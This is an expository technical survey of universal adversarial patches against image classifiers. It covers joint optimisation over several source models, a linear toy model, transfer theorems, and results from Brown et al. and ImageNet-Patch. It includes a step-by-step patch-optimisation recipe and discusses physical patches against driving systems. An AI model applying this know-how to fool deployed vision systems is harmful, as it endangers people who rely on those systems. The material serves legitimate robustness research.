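# Universal Adversarial Patches Across Image Classifiers: Joint Optimisation and Transfer to Unseen Models

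## What a universal adversarial patch is, and what is claimed about it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial patch is a bounded image region, whose colours can be chosen freely, that replaces part of a picture to change the prediction. It may be a printed sticker in front of a camera or a block of pixels pasted into a digital file.

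The best-known example comes from *Adversarial Patch* by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, VGG16 labelled the new one "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Its makers optimised the sticker against five classifiers at once, including VGG16, so the photograph shows what a patch can do to a model used to create it. It doesn't show whether the patch also works on other models. Researchers who want a patch to work on models they didn't use usually optimise it against several models. This practice could be taken to mean either that using several models helps or that a patch won't transfer without it, and the two claims need different evidence.

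### Gradients, attackers and measures

Patch makers mostly use gradients. A neural network computes its output from the pixels through a long chain of sums, products and simple non-linear functions, so one can calculate how much the probability of "toaster" would rise if one colour value in a pixel increased slightly. The gradient is the collection of these rates of change, one for each colour value. Developers use gradients to adjust a classifier's weights during training. Patch makers keep those weights fixed and use gradients to adjust the patch's colours in small steps.

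An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target model's internals, and black-box otherwise. A source model, which many papers call a "surrogate", is one whose gradients or outputs the attacker used to make the patch. An unseen model is one the attacker did not use to make the patch, and transfer means success on an unseen model. Joint optimisation means finding one patch by minimising a loss summed or averaged over several source models. The loss is a number that measures how far the attack is from its goal.

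Much of the research on transfer concerns perturbations rather than patches. A perturbation is a small, bounded change spread over all pixels of an image, whereas a patch is limited in area but can use any colours. Because of these differences, findings about perturbations may not hold for patches.

A targeted attack aims to make the model output one chosen wrong label, such as "toaster". Its targeted success rate is the share of test images that the model assigns to that label. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label. Papers usually measure it by accuracy under attack, which some call "robust accuracy", the share of patched images that the model still classifies correctly. A targeted patch can greatly reduce accuracy even if the model rarely outputs the target label. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) tested its targeted patches on a classifier trained to resist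 perturbations. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 48.6%, but it gave the attacker's label for only 0.3% of the images.

The criterion for success also varies. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made patches covering about 2% of the picture in *LaVAN*. The target label was the most likely one in 74.1% of attempts, but it reached 90% confidence in only 28.3%.

### The patch objective

Brown and colleagues give every candidate patch $p$ a score,

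$$S(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

and look for the patch $\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} S(p)$.

Here $x$ is a picture from a training set $X$, $l$ is a location drawn from a distribution of placements, and $t$ is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, also drawn from a fixed distribution. The operator $A$ applies $t$ to the patch, places it on $x$ at $l$, and returns the resulting image. $\Pr(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label $\hat{y}$ for that image. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pictures, transformations and locations, and $\arg\max$ picks the patch that makes this average highest.

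Because the score uses the logarithm of the probability, raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 2% adds as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 100%. The optimisation therefore gains most from pictures on which the patch still does nothing.

In the workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues write the operator out with a mask $m$, equal to one where the patch lies and to zero elsewhere. With placement counted as part of $t$, the finished image is

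$$t(m \odot p) + t(1-m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch overwrites whatever lay beneath it and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Since the operator is differentiable, the gradient of the classifier's output passes through it to the colours of the patch. The optimiser draws a few pictures and placements, computes the gradient for that sample, moves the patch slightly, and draws again.

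So far the formula contains one classifier. Joint optimisation adds a further average, over $M$ source models:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr\nolimits_i(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $\Pr_i$ is the probability from model $i$. Brown and colleagues describe this step only in words. Pintor and colleagues write the sum over models explicitly and minimise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the target label's probability. That comes to the same thing.

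Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), who worked with perturbations in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, average the models' probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas the formula above averages the logarithms. Suppose that two source models give the target label probabilities of 98% and 2%. The logarithm of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −1.97, so the formula above puts more weight on the model that is not yet fooled. Liu and colleagues note that their objective does not directly reward misleading any individual model, and some of their images failed on source models.

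None of these formulas includes an unseen model. The pictures in $X$ are a sample from a large population of similar pictures, which gives some reason to expect the patch to work on the rest. The source models are a few hand-picked networks, and it is much less clear what population they represent.

### Universal over images, placements or models

A universal patch is one fixed patch meant to work on any image and at many placements. The term does not imply that the patch works on other classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define "universal" as image-agnostic and treat success on other networks as a further property, which they call cross-model universality. They call a perturbation with both properties "doubly universal". For patches, it is safest to add "across models" whenever the claim includes other classifiers.

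A patch can have one of these properties without the others. Karmon and colleagues first made patches for one picture and one position. When they shifted such a patch by a single pixel, the classifier returned to its original answer with high confidence. Moving the patch to another picture also failed, unless they moved a border from the old picture with it. They then changed the procedure so that each step used a random position and a random picture from a set of 100. The resulting patches worked on new pictures and in most positions. A version with values outside the normal colour range produced at least 90% confidence in the target label at 83% of positions. They ran all of these tests on one network, Inception v3. Karmon and colleagues call the patches "specific to a model they were trained on", but they did not test this on a second classifier.

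Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how well untargeted universal perturbations transfer between networks. The perturbation they computed on GoogLeNet changed the label of 78.9% of test images on GoogLeNet itself, and of 39% to 46% on five other networks. Their perturbation from VGG-19 transferred better, changing 77.8% of labels on VGG-19 and 54% to 74% on the other networks. Universality over images therefore carried over partly to other models, to a degree that depended on the pair of models.

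A perturbation can also transfer between models without being universal across images. Liu and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of 100 photographs, and many of these transferred to a network that had not been used to compute them. The method does not optimise a perturbation to work on any other photograph. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (2020), which deals with perturbations despite its title, likewise distinguishes using an ensemble of images to find one universal perturbation from using an ensemble of models to improve transfer.

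### Three strengths of the claim

The claim about joint optimisation comes in at least three strengths.

1. Joint optimisation helps: a patch made against several source models transfers better than a patch made against one.
2. Joint optimisation is needed for targeted transfer: without it, unseen models do not give the attacker's chosen label.
3. Joint optimisation is needed for any transfer: without it, unseen models do not even make mistakes.

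One patch that clearly transfers without joint optimisation would refute the literal claim that joint optimisation is needed for any transfer. To refute the claim about targeted transfer, the patch would have to make the unseen model output the chosen label. Both tests need a threshold for what success rate counts as transfer, because almost any patch will occasionally fool an unseen model. Testing the claim that joint optimisation helps requires comparing patches made with and without it.

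Most sources claim only that patches optimised against several models transfer better than patches optimised against one. Pintor and colleagues say that the ensemble forces the algorithm to find patches effective against all the source models, "boosting the transferability". *DOEPatch* (2023), a paper on object detectors (programs that locate and name objects in a picture), says that when an attacker optimises an image until it deceives several models, the success rate against unknown ones "will also increase". Liu and colleagues state the idea as a hypothesis. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* gives the reason that the optimisation is less likely to get stuck in a solution peculiar to one model. These claims don't rule out a patch from a single source model that transfers tolerably well.

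For targeted transfer, Liu and colleagues come nearest to claiming that more than one source model is needed. They write that targeted examples from existing approaches "almost never transfer with their target labels". In their optimisation-based tests with one source model, no other network gave the target label to more than 4% of the images. But they were writing about the methods of 2016 and about perturbations fitted to one photograph at a time, so their statement doesn't rule out a better method that needs only one source model.

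None of these papers asserts outright the strongest version of the claim, that a patch from one source model cannot transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closest, but it says only that examples from a single model "usually exhibit poor transferability across black-box detectors". It optimises one patch over an ensemble for that reason. The strongest version is an inference from the habit of using ensembles, but the inference is weak, because using an ensemble does not show that one model would have failed. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), for instance, describes training against "a different model" as one way to attack a black box, and then uses a large ensemble for the purpose.

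Some sources contradict the strongest version of the claim. Liu and colleagues call transferable untargeted examples "easy to find", and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each of their perturbations on a single network. *BB-Patch* (2024) reports a patch made with one classifier that lowered the accuracy of two others. According to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, other models often misclassify an example optimised against one model, and even assign it the same class. That would also count against the claim about targeted transfer.

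### What "in advance" means

Once a patch is printed, nobody can change its colours to suit the model behind a particular camera. Brown and colleagues imagine one person creating a patch offline and others downloading, printing and using it without knowing the "type of classifier being attacked". *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly points out that an attacker who places a physical patch on a road is unlikely to know which architecture a vehicle uses.

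A "black box" model is not always an unseen model. Under the definition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a black box attacker can observe the target's outputs. Such an attacker may query the target while making the patch, as in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023). The target is then no longer unseen, because its outputs were used to make the patch, even though its internals remain hidden.

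### What a fair test needs

These claims have to be tested on unseen models, which can be more or less similar to the models used to create the attack. In the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a perturbation computed on VGG-16 fooled its close relative VGG-19 on 73.1% of images and the more distant CaffeNet on 55.8%. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, the target was an ordinary ResNet50 and the source ensemble included two ResNet50s trained for robustness, so the attack had already been optimised on the target's architecture, though with different weights. The same paper displays the top five of 64 attacks, which show the best case rather than average performance.

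The test also needs a comparison patch made on one model, with the same size and target label, and tested on the same unseen model. Otherwise the experiment can show that jointly optimised patches transfer, but not that joint optimisation is the reason. Brown and colleagues tested a patch made on four models against a fifth, but they tested their single-model patch only on the model used to make it, so their design cannot distinguish between the three strengths of the claim.

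Ratios can mislead when comparing how well patches transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* defines a transfer rate that divides success on other models by success on the source model. By such a measure, a patch that succeeds on 20% of images on its source model and 10% on other models scores higher than one that succeeds on 100% and 40%, although the second patch succeeds four times as often on unseen models.

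A control patch is a random or ordinary image of the same size, used to measure how much harm comes from covering part of the picture. That harm can be large. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, completed 68.75% of its tasks without a patch, 48.98% with a random patch, 48.15% with a blank one and 35.5% with a patch optimised on a related model. The optimised patch therefore lowered the completion rate by about 33 points, while the blank patch lowered it by about 21.

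The right control depends on the attack. A random patch is a strong control when the measure is accuracy, which is how Pintor and colleagues use it. It is much less useful for a targeted attack, since random colours will seldom make a classifier output "toaster". Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a real toaster as their control, which tests whether the patch has more effect than adding the target object to the picture.

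## Theory: why a patch made for one model may fail on another

Part of a classifier's gradient comes from patterns that most classifiers respond to, such as the rounded outline of a toaster. The rest comes from chance details of how that classifier was trained, such as its random starting weights or the order of its training pictures. The optimiser uses both parts because both raise the target score, but the second part doesn't help on an unseen model. The patch has overfitted to the model it was made for, just as a classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training pictures and does worse on new ones.

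### A toy example with linear models

An invented example makes the effect easy to calculate. It is only an illustration, since real networks are not linear.

Suppose each model computes its "toaster" score by multiplying every colour value by a fixed weight and adding the results. A patch $p$ at a fixed position then adds $w \cdot p$ to the score of a model with weights $w$, whatever the rest of the picture contains. The patch is therefore universal over images, and only its transfer between models remains in question.

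Let model $i$ have weights $w_i = s + r_i$. The shared part $s$ is the same in every model and has length 1. The private part $r_i$ has length 3 and is perpendicular to $s$ and to every other model's private part. The patch must have length 1.

Joint optimisation on $T$ models maximises the average score, $(s + \bar{r}) \cdot p$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the $T$ private parts. Because these are perpendicular to one another, the squared length of $\bar{r}$ is $T \cdot 9 / T^2 = 9/T$. The best patch of length 1 points in the direction of $s + \bar{r}$:

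$$\hat{p} = \frac{s + \bar{r}}{\sqrt{1 + 9/T}}$$

An unseen model's private part is perpendicular to everything in this patch, so only $s$ contributes to the model's score, which is $1/\sqrt{1+9/T}$. A source model's private part adds $r_i \cdot \bar{r} = 9/T$ before the division by $\sqrt{1+9/T}$, so the model's score is $(1+9/T)/\sqrt{1+9/T} = \sqrt{1+9/T}$.

| Source models | Score on a source model | Score on an unseen model |
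|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Averaging across models shrinks the components specific to each model, which point in different directions, and leaves the shared component intact. The patch becomes weaker on its source models and stronger on unseen ones. Each additional model helps less, so going from one model to four adds 0.24 to the unseen score, while a similar gain from nine models requires going to 64.

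A patch of length 1 made on one model still adds 0.32 to an unseen model's "toaster" score. Whether the patch fails depends on how much it must add before the model outputs "toaster". If the threshold is 0.5, the one-model patch fails and the four-model patch succeeds, but if it is 0.3, both succeed. A stronger patch can also make up for using fewer models, since a one-model patch of length 2 adds 0.63, more than a four-model patch of length 1.

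Extra source models help only when the models have both a shared part and private parts. Without private parts, all models are identical, so a patch made on one already reaches the maximum score of 1 on the others. If there is no shared part, a patch scores zero on unseen models, regardless of the number of source models. It still scores $3/\sqrt{T}$ on each source model, so an attacker who tested only on those models could easily overlook the failure.

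If 64 source models are near-copies with the same private part, averaging does not shrink that part, and the unseen score stays at 0.32. Sixteen copies of each of four models help no more than the four models alone. Partial resemblance also limits the unseen score. Let the cosine between any two private parts be $\rho$, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. As $T$ grows, the squared length of $\bar{r}$ then approaches $9\rho$ instead of zero, so any number of such models helps no more than $1/\rho$ independent ones. With a cosine of 0.1, the unseen score cannot exceed about 0.73.

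A patch scores higher on an unseen model that resembles its source model. If the "unseen" model is a near-copy of the only source model, the patch scores about 3.16 on it, ten times its score on an unrelated model. A test on a similar model therefore gives little information about transfer in general.

### Source models as a sample from a population

The source models in the toy example are like the training data for a classifier. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) take this comparison from earlier work in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, with unseen models as the test data. They add that an attack can overfit a whole ensemble, because simply averaging the models' outputs ignores how much their gradients differ.

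The comparison suggests treating the source models as a random sample from a large population of classifiers. The ideal attack would minimise the average loss over the population, but an attacker can only minimise the average over the sample. Statistical methods can estimate the difference between these two averages.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the Liu, Chen and colleagues of 2016, derive such a result for targeted perturbations. Let $\mathbb{L}(x)$ be the average loss of an attacked image $x$ over the population, let $x^*$ be the image that minimises it, and let $\hat{x}$ be the image that minimises the average loss over $T$ source models. If the source models are independent draws from the population, and if $\hat{x}$ approaches $x^*$ as $T$ grows, then

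$$\sqrt{T}\,(\hat{x} - x^*) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; H^{-1} C H^{-1}\right)$$

The arrow means that for large $T$ the quantity on the left behaves like a draw from the normal distribution on the right. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathbb{L}$ at $x^*$, which measures how steeply the loss rises away from the optimum. $C$ is the covariance of the individual models' gradients at $x^*$, which measures how much the image change indicated by the gradient varies between models.

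The proof starts at $x^*$, where the population's average gradient is zero. By the central limit theorem, the average of $T$ sampled gradients there differs from zero by a random amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The optimised image $\hat{x}$ lies just far enough from $x^*$ to cancel that amount, so the error in the image is also of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the excess loss $\mathbb{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathbb{L}(x^*)$ is of order $1/T$. Using four times as many models therefore halves the error in the image and cuts the excess loss to a quarter. The toy patch behaves in the same way. Going from 64 to 256 models reduces its distance from the ideal patch $s$ from 0.36 to 0.19 and its shortfall in score from 0.064 to 0.017.

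The argument also applies to a patch if we let $x$ be the patch's colours and also average the loss over pictures and placements. Adding pictures then reduces only the error that comes from the choice of pictures, so a patch made with one classifier is still fitted to a sample of one classifier, even if it was made with a million photographs.

The theorem depends on two assumptions that may not hold in practice. First, the proof sets the gradient to zero at the optimum, which is justified only if the optimum lies strictly inside the permitted range. Perturbations can change each colour value only by a limited amount, and a patch's colours must stay between black and full brightness. At such a limit, the gradient need not be zero. The same rates can still hold despite a limit, as they do in the toy example, but the proof does not cover that case. Second, the proof assumes that $\hat{x}$ converges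 to $x^*$, whereas an optimiser on deep networks may stop at a poorer local solution.

The result also assumes that $T$ is large, and it is unclear how large it must be. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues (2024) put the excess loss at about $D/(2T)$, where $D$ is the number of colour values in the image. Their images have 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, so $D$ is 150,528, and the formula gives 1,176 for $T = 64$ models. The losses they measured lie between 0 and 10, so 64 models are evidently far too few for the formula to predict the loss.

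Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Most classifiers that attackers can download were trained on ImageNet, and many belong to a few architecture families. Such models are closer to the near-copies in the toy example than to independent draws. Liu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their public models do not strictly meet the assumption. They say the theorems indicate convergence but do not directly relate to their measurements, in which attack success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of models.

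Even if every assumption holds, the theorem is only about the distance between the attacker's image and the best image for the population. That best image may still be ineffective. In the toy example without a shared part, adding models brings the attacker's image closer to a best image that scores zero.

### Error bounds and the role of diversity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, do without the assumption of independence. They study untargeted perturbations, for which the attacker wants a high loss on the correct label. Let $L_P(z)$ be the average loss of an attacked example $z$ over the population of models, $L_E(z)$ its average loss over $N$ source models, and $z^*$ the permitted example with the highest $L_P$. They define the transferability error as

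$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

and show that it is at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ on any example. One can split the error into three differences:

$$\left[L_P(z^*) - L_E(z^*)\right] + \left[L_E(z^*) - L_E(z)\right] + \left[L_E(z) - L_P(z)\right]$$

The middle difference cannot be positive if the attacker has found the example with the highest loss on the source models. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap. Such an attack therefore transfers nearly as well as possible if the source models represent the population accurately on every permitted example.

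The main theorem of Yao and colleagues bounds this error by the sum of two terms. One is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a method can fit noise. To compute it, one tosses a coin for each source model and looks for an example with high loss on the models that drew heads and low loss on the rest. If such an example exists for most sequences of tosses, the attacker can exploit the quirks of individual models. For simple fully connected networks, the upper limit on this complexity falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and rises with the size of their weights.

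The other term also falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it contains a penalty for dependence between the source models. The penalty measures how far the models' joint distribution is from the one they would have if they were independent, so it is zero for independent models and grows as they become more alike. Exact copies violate a condition of the theorem, so the theorem gives no finite bound for them. This matches the toy example, where adding copies did not help.

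Yao and colleagues also use "diversity" to mean the variance of the models' predictions on the attacked example. With a squared loss, the average loss over the population is the sum of this variance and the loss of the average prediction, which they call vulnerability. A higher variance at the same vulnerability therefore means a smaller transferability error. They take this as a reason to choose source models that are both strong and diverse, though they note a trade-off between the two.

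But higher variance can raise the average loss even when the attack fools fewer models. Suppose the correct answer is +1 and a model is right when its output is positive. If every model outputs −0.5 on the attacked image, all of them are wrong and the average squared loss is 2.25. If half output −1.5 and half output +0.5, the average output is the same, but the variance is 1 and the average loss rises to 3.25. By the formula, the second attack transfers better, although it fools only half of the models.

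In practice the variance made little difference. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 of them in one attack. When they tracked the attacks step by step, the variance was about a tenth of the loss. When they added models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability. Differences between source models seem to matter mainly because they keep the parts private to each model from adding up, and much less because the models respond differently to the finished image.

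The bound is also too loose to show that one model is insufficient. If losses lie between 0 and $\beta$, the transferability error cannot exceed $\beta$. At 95% confidence, and with fully independent models, the second term of the bound alone exceeds $\beta$ when $N$ is below 92. For ensembles smaller than this, including a single model, the theorem does not rule out any possible error.

### Gradients point in different directions, but boundaries align

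Measurements on real networks give some idea of how large the shared part is. Liu and colleagues (2016) computed the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers on the same photographs. The average cosines between different models' gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. They were still weakly related, since these averages are several times larger than the cosine of about 0.003 (in magnitude) typical of two random directions in a space of about 150,000 colour values. Xiong and colleagues also found very low similarity between the gradients of different models on a sampled image.

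The cosine between any two models in the toy example is 0.1. Increasing the length of the private part to 7 would lower it to 0.02. A patch made on one model would then score 7.07 on that model and 0.14 on an unseen one, a fiftieth as much. If networks behaved like this, attacks made on one model would hardly transfer to others.

Yet untargeted perturbations do transfer. Liu and colleagues (2016) took photographs that ResNet-152 classified correctly and moved them one step along the gradient of VGG-16, a network of a different design. ResNet-152's accuracy on these photographs fell to 20%, compared with 83% when random noise of about the same size was added instead.

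The explanation may lie in the decision boundaries, the borders between regions of images that receive different labels. Liu and colleagues (2016) examined a flat slice of the space of images around a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed the gradient of VGG-16, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. For each of five networks, they marked the region of the slice where the network gave the correct label. The borders of these regions aligned closely, and every region was narrower along the gradient of VGG-16 than along the random direction. The regions were narrow even in the direction that should at first have made the correct label more likely.

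The linear example underestimates transfer because a gradient describes the slope of the output at only one point. The slope is different after a large change to the image, and a patch works if it moves the image across the border between classes. Two networks can have almost perpendicular gradients at the original photograph and still have their borders in similar places.

The drawing also showed a private quirk of VGG-16, a small hole inside its correct region where it gave a wrong label and the other four networks did not. Liu and colleagues (2016) suggest that such holes may partly explain why very small perturbations transfer poorly. Their perturbations with a typical change of less than 2 units on the 255-unit colour scale each fooled the source model, but the other networks kept an accuracy of at least 84%. With changes of about 23 units, that accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. A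 patch also makes large changes, though only to some of the pixels, so it need not rely on such holes.

Targeted attacks have a smaller region to reach. Liu and colleagues (2016) drew another slice for an image optimised against four of the networks, this time marking where each network gave the attacker's label. The regions of the four source models aligned well. The unseen model, ResNet-101, also had a region with almost the same centre, but it was much smaller. In the slice along the gradient of VGG-16, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so most target labels did not occur there. Leaving the correct region is much easier than reaching one particular wrong region, which helps to explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily.

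These drawings show two of about 150,000 dimensions, and both use the same photograph. They illustrate how transfer can happen, but establishing how often boundaries align would take many more images. The wrong labels provide some broader evidence. When an image from the one-step attack on VGG-16 fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 35% of cases, depending on the pair. That is far more often than if each network had picked a wrong label at random from about a thousand.

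### Shared predictive features

Networks with different architectures may agree because they learned from similar data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the image can reverse. In a task with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is a number computed from the image $x$, and it is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is clearly positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

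To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave each one a chosen label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They relabelled the images to match, so that almost all the labels looked wrong to a human, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. It could not have learned to do this from defects peculiar to the first classifier, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are associated with the labels in real images.

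This gives the shared part $s$ of the toy example a concrete meaning. Two models trained on similar data are likely to find similar predictive patterns, so a perturbation that changes these patterns affects both. The more the training data differ, the smaller the shared part may be. But this account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use such patterns. A new classifier cannot learn to classify real images from them. An optimiser working on a single model can exploit either kind of weakness.

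Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes to an image are allowed, and Ilyas and colleagues allow only small ones. A patch can also display features that small changes cannot create, such as the shape and shine of a toaster. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are related, and that non-robust features may be easier for people to interpret than they appear in perturbations. The paper uses this relationship to make targeted perturbations that transfer well.

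If averaging over models removes features specific to one model and leaves shared ones, an image made against more models should look more like the target class. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of a cat so that classifiers would label it "dog", using ensembles of one to ten models. The image looked markedly more like a dog when they used more models. However, they had picked a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and they judged the results by eye. Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the same trend. When they allowed larger changes and used 64 classifiers, deer antlers and car tyres became recognisable in the images.

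Elsayed and colleagues also tested people. They made perturbations against ten models and showed the altered images to 38 volunteers for about a fifteenth of a second. In one condition, volunteers had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the attacker's label significantly more often than chance, so the perturbations affected human vision too. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that the ensemble was important, but no volunteer saw images made against a single model, and they list "Was model ensembling crucial to transfer?" as an open question.

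Given the trend towards recognisable images, a patch optimised against more and more models may end up close to a picture of the target object, such as a toaster. It would then transfer because unseen models also classify pictures of that object correctly.

### What it would take to prove that one model is not enough

The theorems of Liu and colleagues (2024) and of Yao and colleagues limit how far an attack on many models can fall short of the best possible one. Proving that several models are necessary would instead require showing that no method using a single source model can exceed a stated success rate on unseen models.

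Such a proof is possible in the toy example. Suppose the attacker knows the weights $w = s + r$ of one model and the lengths of the two parts, but not their directions. The shared part must have a component of 0.32 along $w$, but the rest of it could point in any direction perpendicular to $w$. The attacker has no reason to prefer one of these directions, so the best choice is a patch along $w$. No method can have an expected score above 0.32 on an unseen model.

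That proof depends on how little a linear model reveals. An attacker with a real network can also study how it responds to many pictures, and to shifted or resized versions of each. Averaging over many shifts mostly removes quirks that disappear when the picture moves by a few pixels, but keeps features such as the outline of a toaster. If such averaging shortened the private part in the toy example from 3 to 1, a patch made on one model would score 0.71, the same as a patch made on nine models without averaging. In general, dividing the length of the private part by $k$ has the same effect as using $k^2$ times as many models. The usual patch objective already averages over pictures, positions and rotations, so it may remove some quirks even with one source model.

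Besides ensembles, Yao and colleagues list input transformations and improved optimisation procedures as ways to increase transfer. They also cite Wang and Farnia, who found that attacks transfer better when the source model has a smaller generalisation error, the gap between its performance on training pictures and on new ones. An attack made on one well-chosen source model may therefore transfer as well as one made on several poor ones.

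Theory thus supports the claim that joint optimisation helps, provided that the models share features the patch can exploit and differ in their other features. It also predicts that a few dissimilar source models will help more than many similar ones. It does not establish that a patch needs several source models to transfer, because that depends on the required success rate, the patch's size, and how well other methods suppress a single model's quirks.

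## Tests of jointly optimised patches on unseen classifiers

Brown and colleagues ran the earliest test of this kind. In this black-box test, they optimised one patch against four of five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and measured how often the fifth gave the target label. They compared this patch with one optimised and tested on all five models, one optimised and tested on a single model, and a photograph of a toaster.

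They tested the patch at several sizes, each a fixed fraction of the picture. At each size, they pasted it at random positions on 400 random ImageNet pictures and counted how many got the target label. With 400 pictures, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

Brown and colleagues plot success rates against patch size but give no percentages in the text. They conclude that their patches were far more effective than the toaster photograph. They note that reliable targeted success on an unseen model takes a much larger patch than an untargeted white-box attack on one picture. In one such attack, other researchers fooled a classifier on most pictures by changing one of each picture's 1,024 pixels.

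A patch optimised on four models can therefore produce the attacker's label on a fifth, and it does so more often than a picture of the target object. Brown and colleagues do not name the fifth model, so it is less clear how much it differed from the other four. If it was VGG16 or VGG19, the other of those two closely related models was among the four used to make the patch.

"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) attributes the patch's power to the fact that each ImageNet photograph has only one correct label, even if it contains several objects. A classifier must therefore learn to pick out the most salient object, and the optimiser can make a patch more salient than any real object. This would apply to every classifier trained in the same way, which gives some reason to expect transfer.

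Without a single-model patch tried on the same unseen model, however, the test cannot show that four source models were necessary.

### Making the ImageNet-Patch patches

Pintor and colleagues tested jointly optimised patches on far more classifiers and published exact figures. They released their ten patches as a dataset, ImageNet-Patch, so that other researchers could test a classifier without optimising their own. The target labels are "soap dispenser", "cornet", "plate", "banana", "cup", "typewriter keyboard", "electric guitar", "hair spray", "sock" and "cellular phone".

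The source models, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, are all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and combine the local patterns they detect into larger ones. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

The optimisation uses only 20 training pictures, each from a different class and none from the target class. It starts from a patch of random colours. Pintor and colleagues then repeat the following round 5,000 times:

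1. Set the running total of gradients to zero.
2. Take one training picture and paste the patch on it, rotated by a random angle of up to 22.5 degrees and shifted by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis.
3. For each of the three source models, compute how the loss for the target label changes with the patch's colours. Divide this gradient by 60, the number of models times the number of pictures, and add it to the total.
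4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other 19 pictures.
5. Move the patch's colours one step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Each patch takes 300,000 gradient computations. All three models receive the same picture with the patch in the same place. The patch stays at 50 by 50 pixels throughout optimisation, whereas Brown and colleagues varied its size.

To test the patches, Pintor and colleagues pasted each one on 5,000 new images with fresh random rotations and shifts, which gave 50,000 patched images. They ran 127 classifiers on these and published detailed results for 15, including the three source models.

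### Results on unseen classifiers

The table gives the figures as percentages, averaged over the ten patches. The last three columns show how often the model ranked the target label first, in its top five, and in its top ten. Each of the last three rows gives the range over three unseen models.

| Classifier | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy under attack | Target first | Target in top 5 | Target in top 10 |
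|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (source) | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 50.4 | 61.3 |
| ResNet18 (source) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 | 73.9 | 83.9 |
| SqueezeNet (source) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 32.6 | 48.2 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 31.7 | 42.6 |
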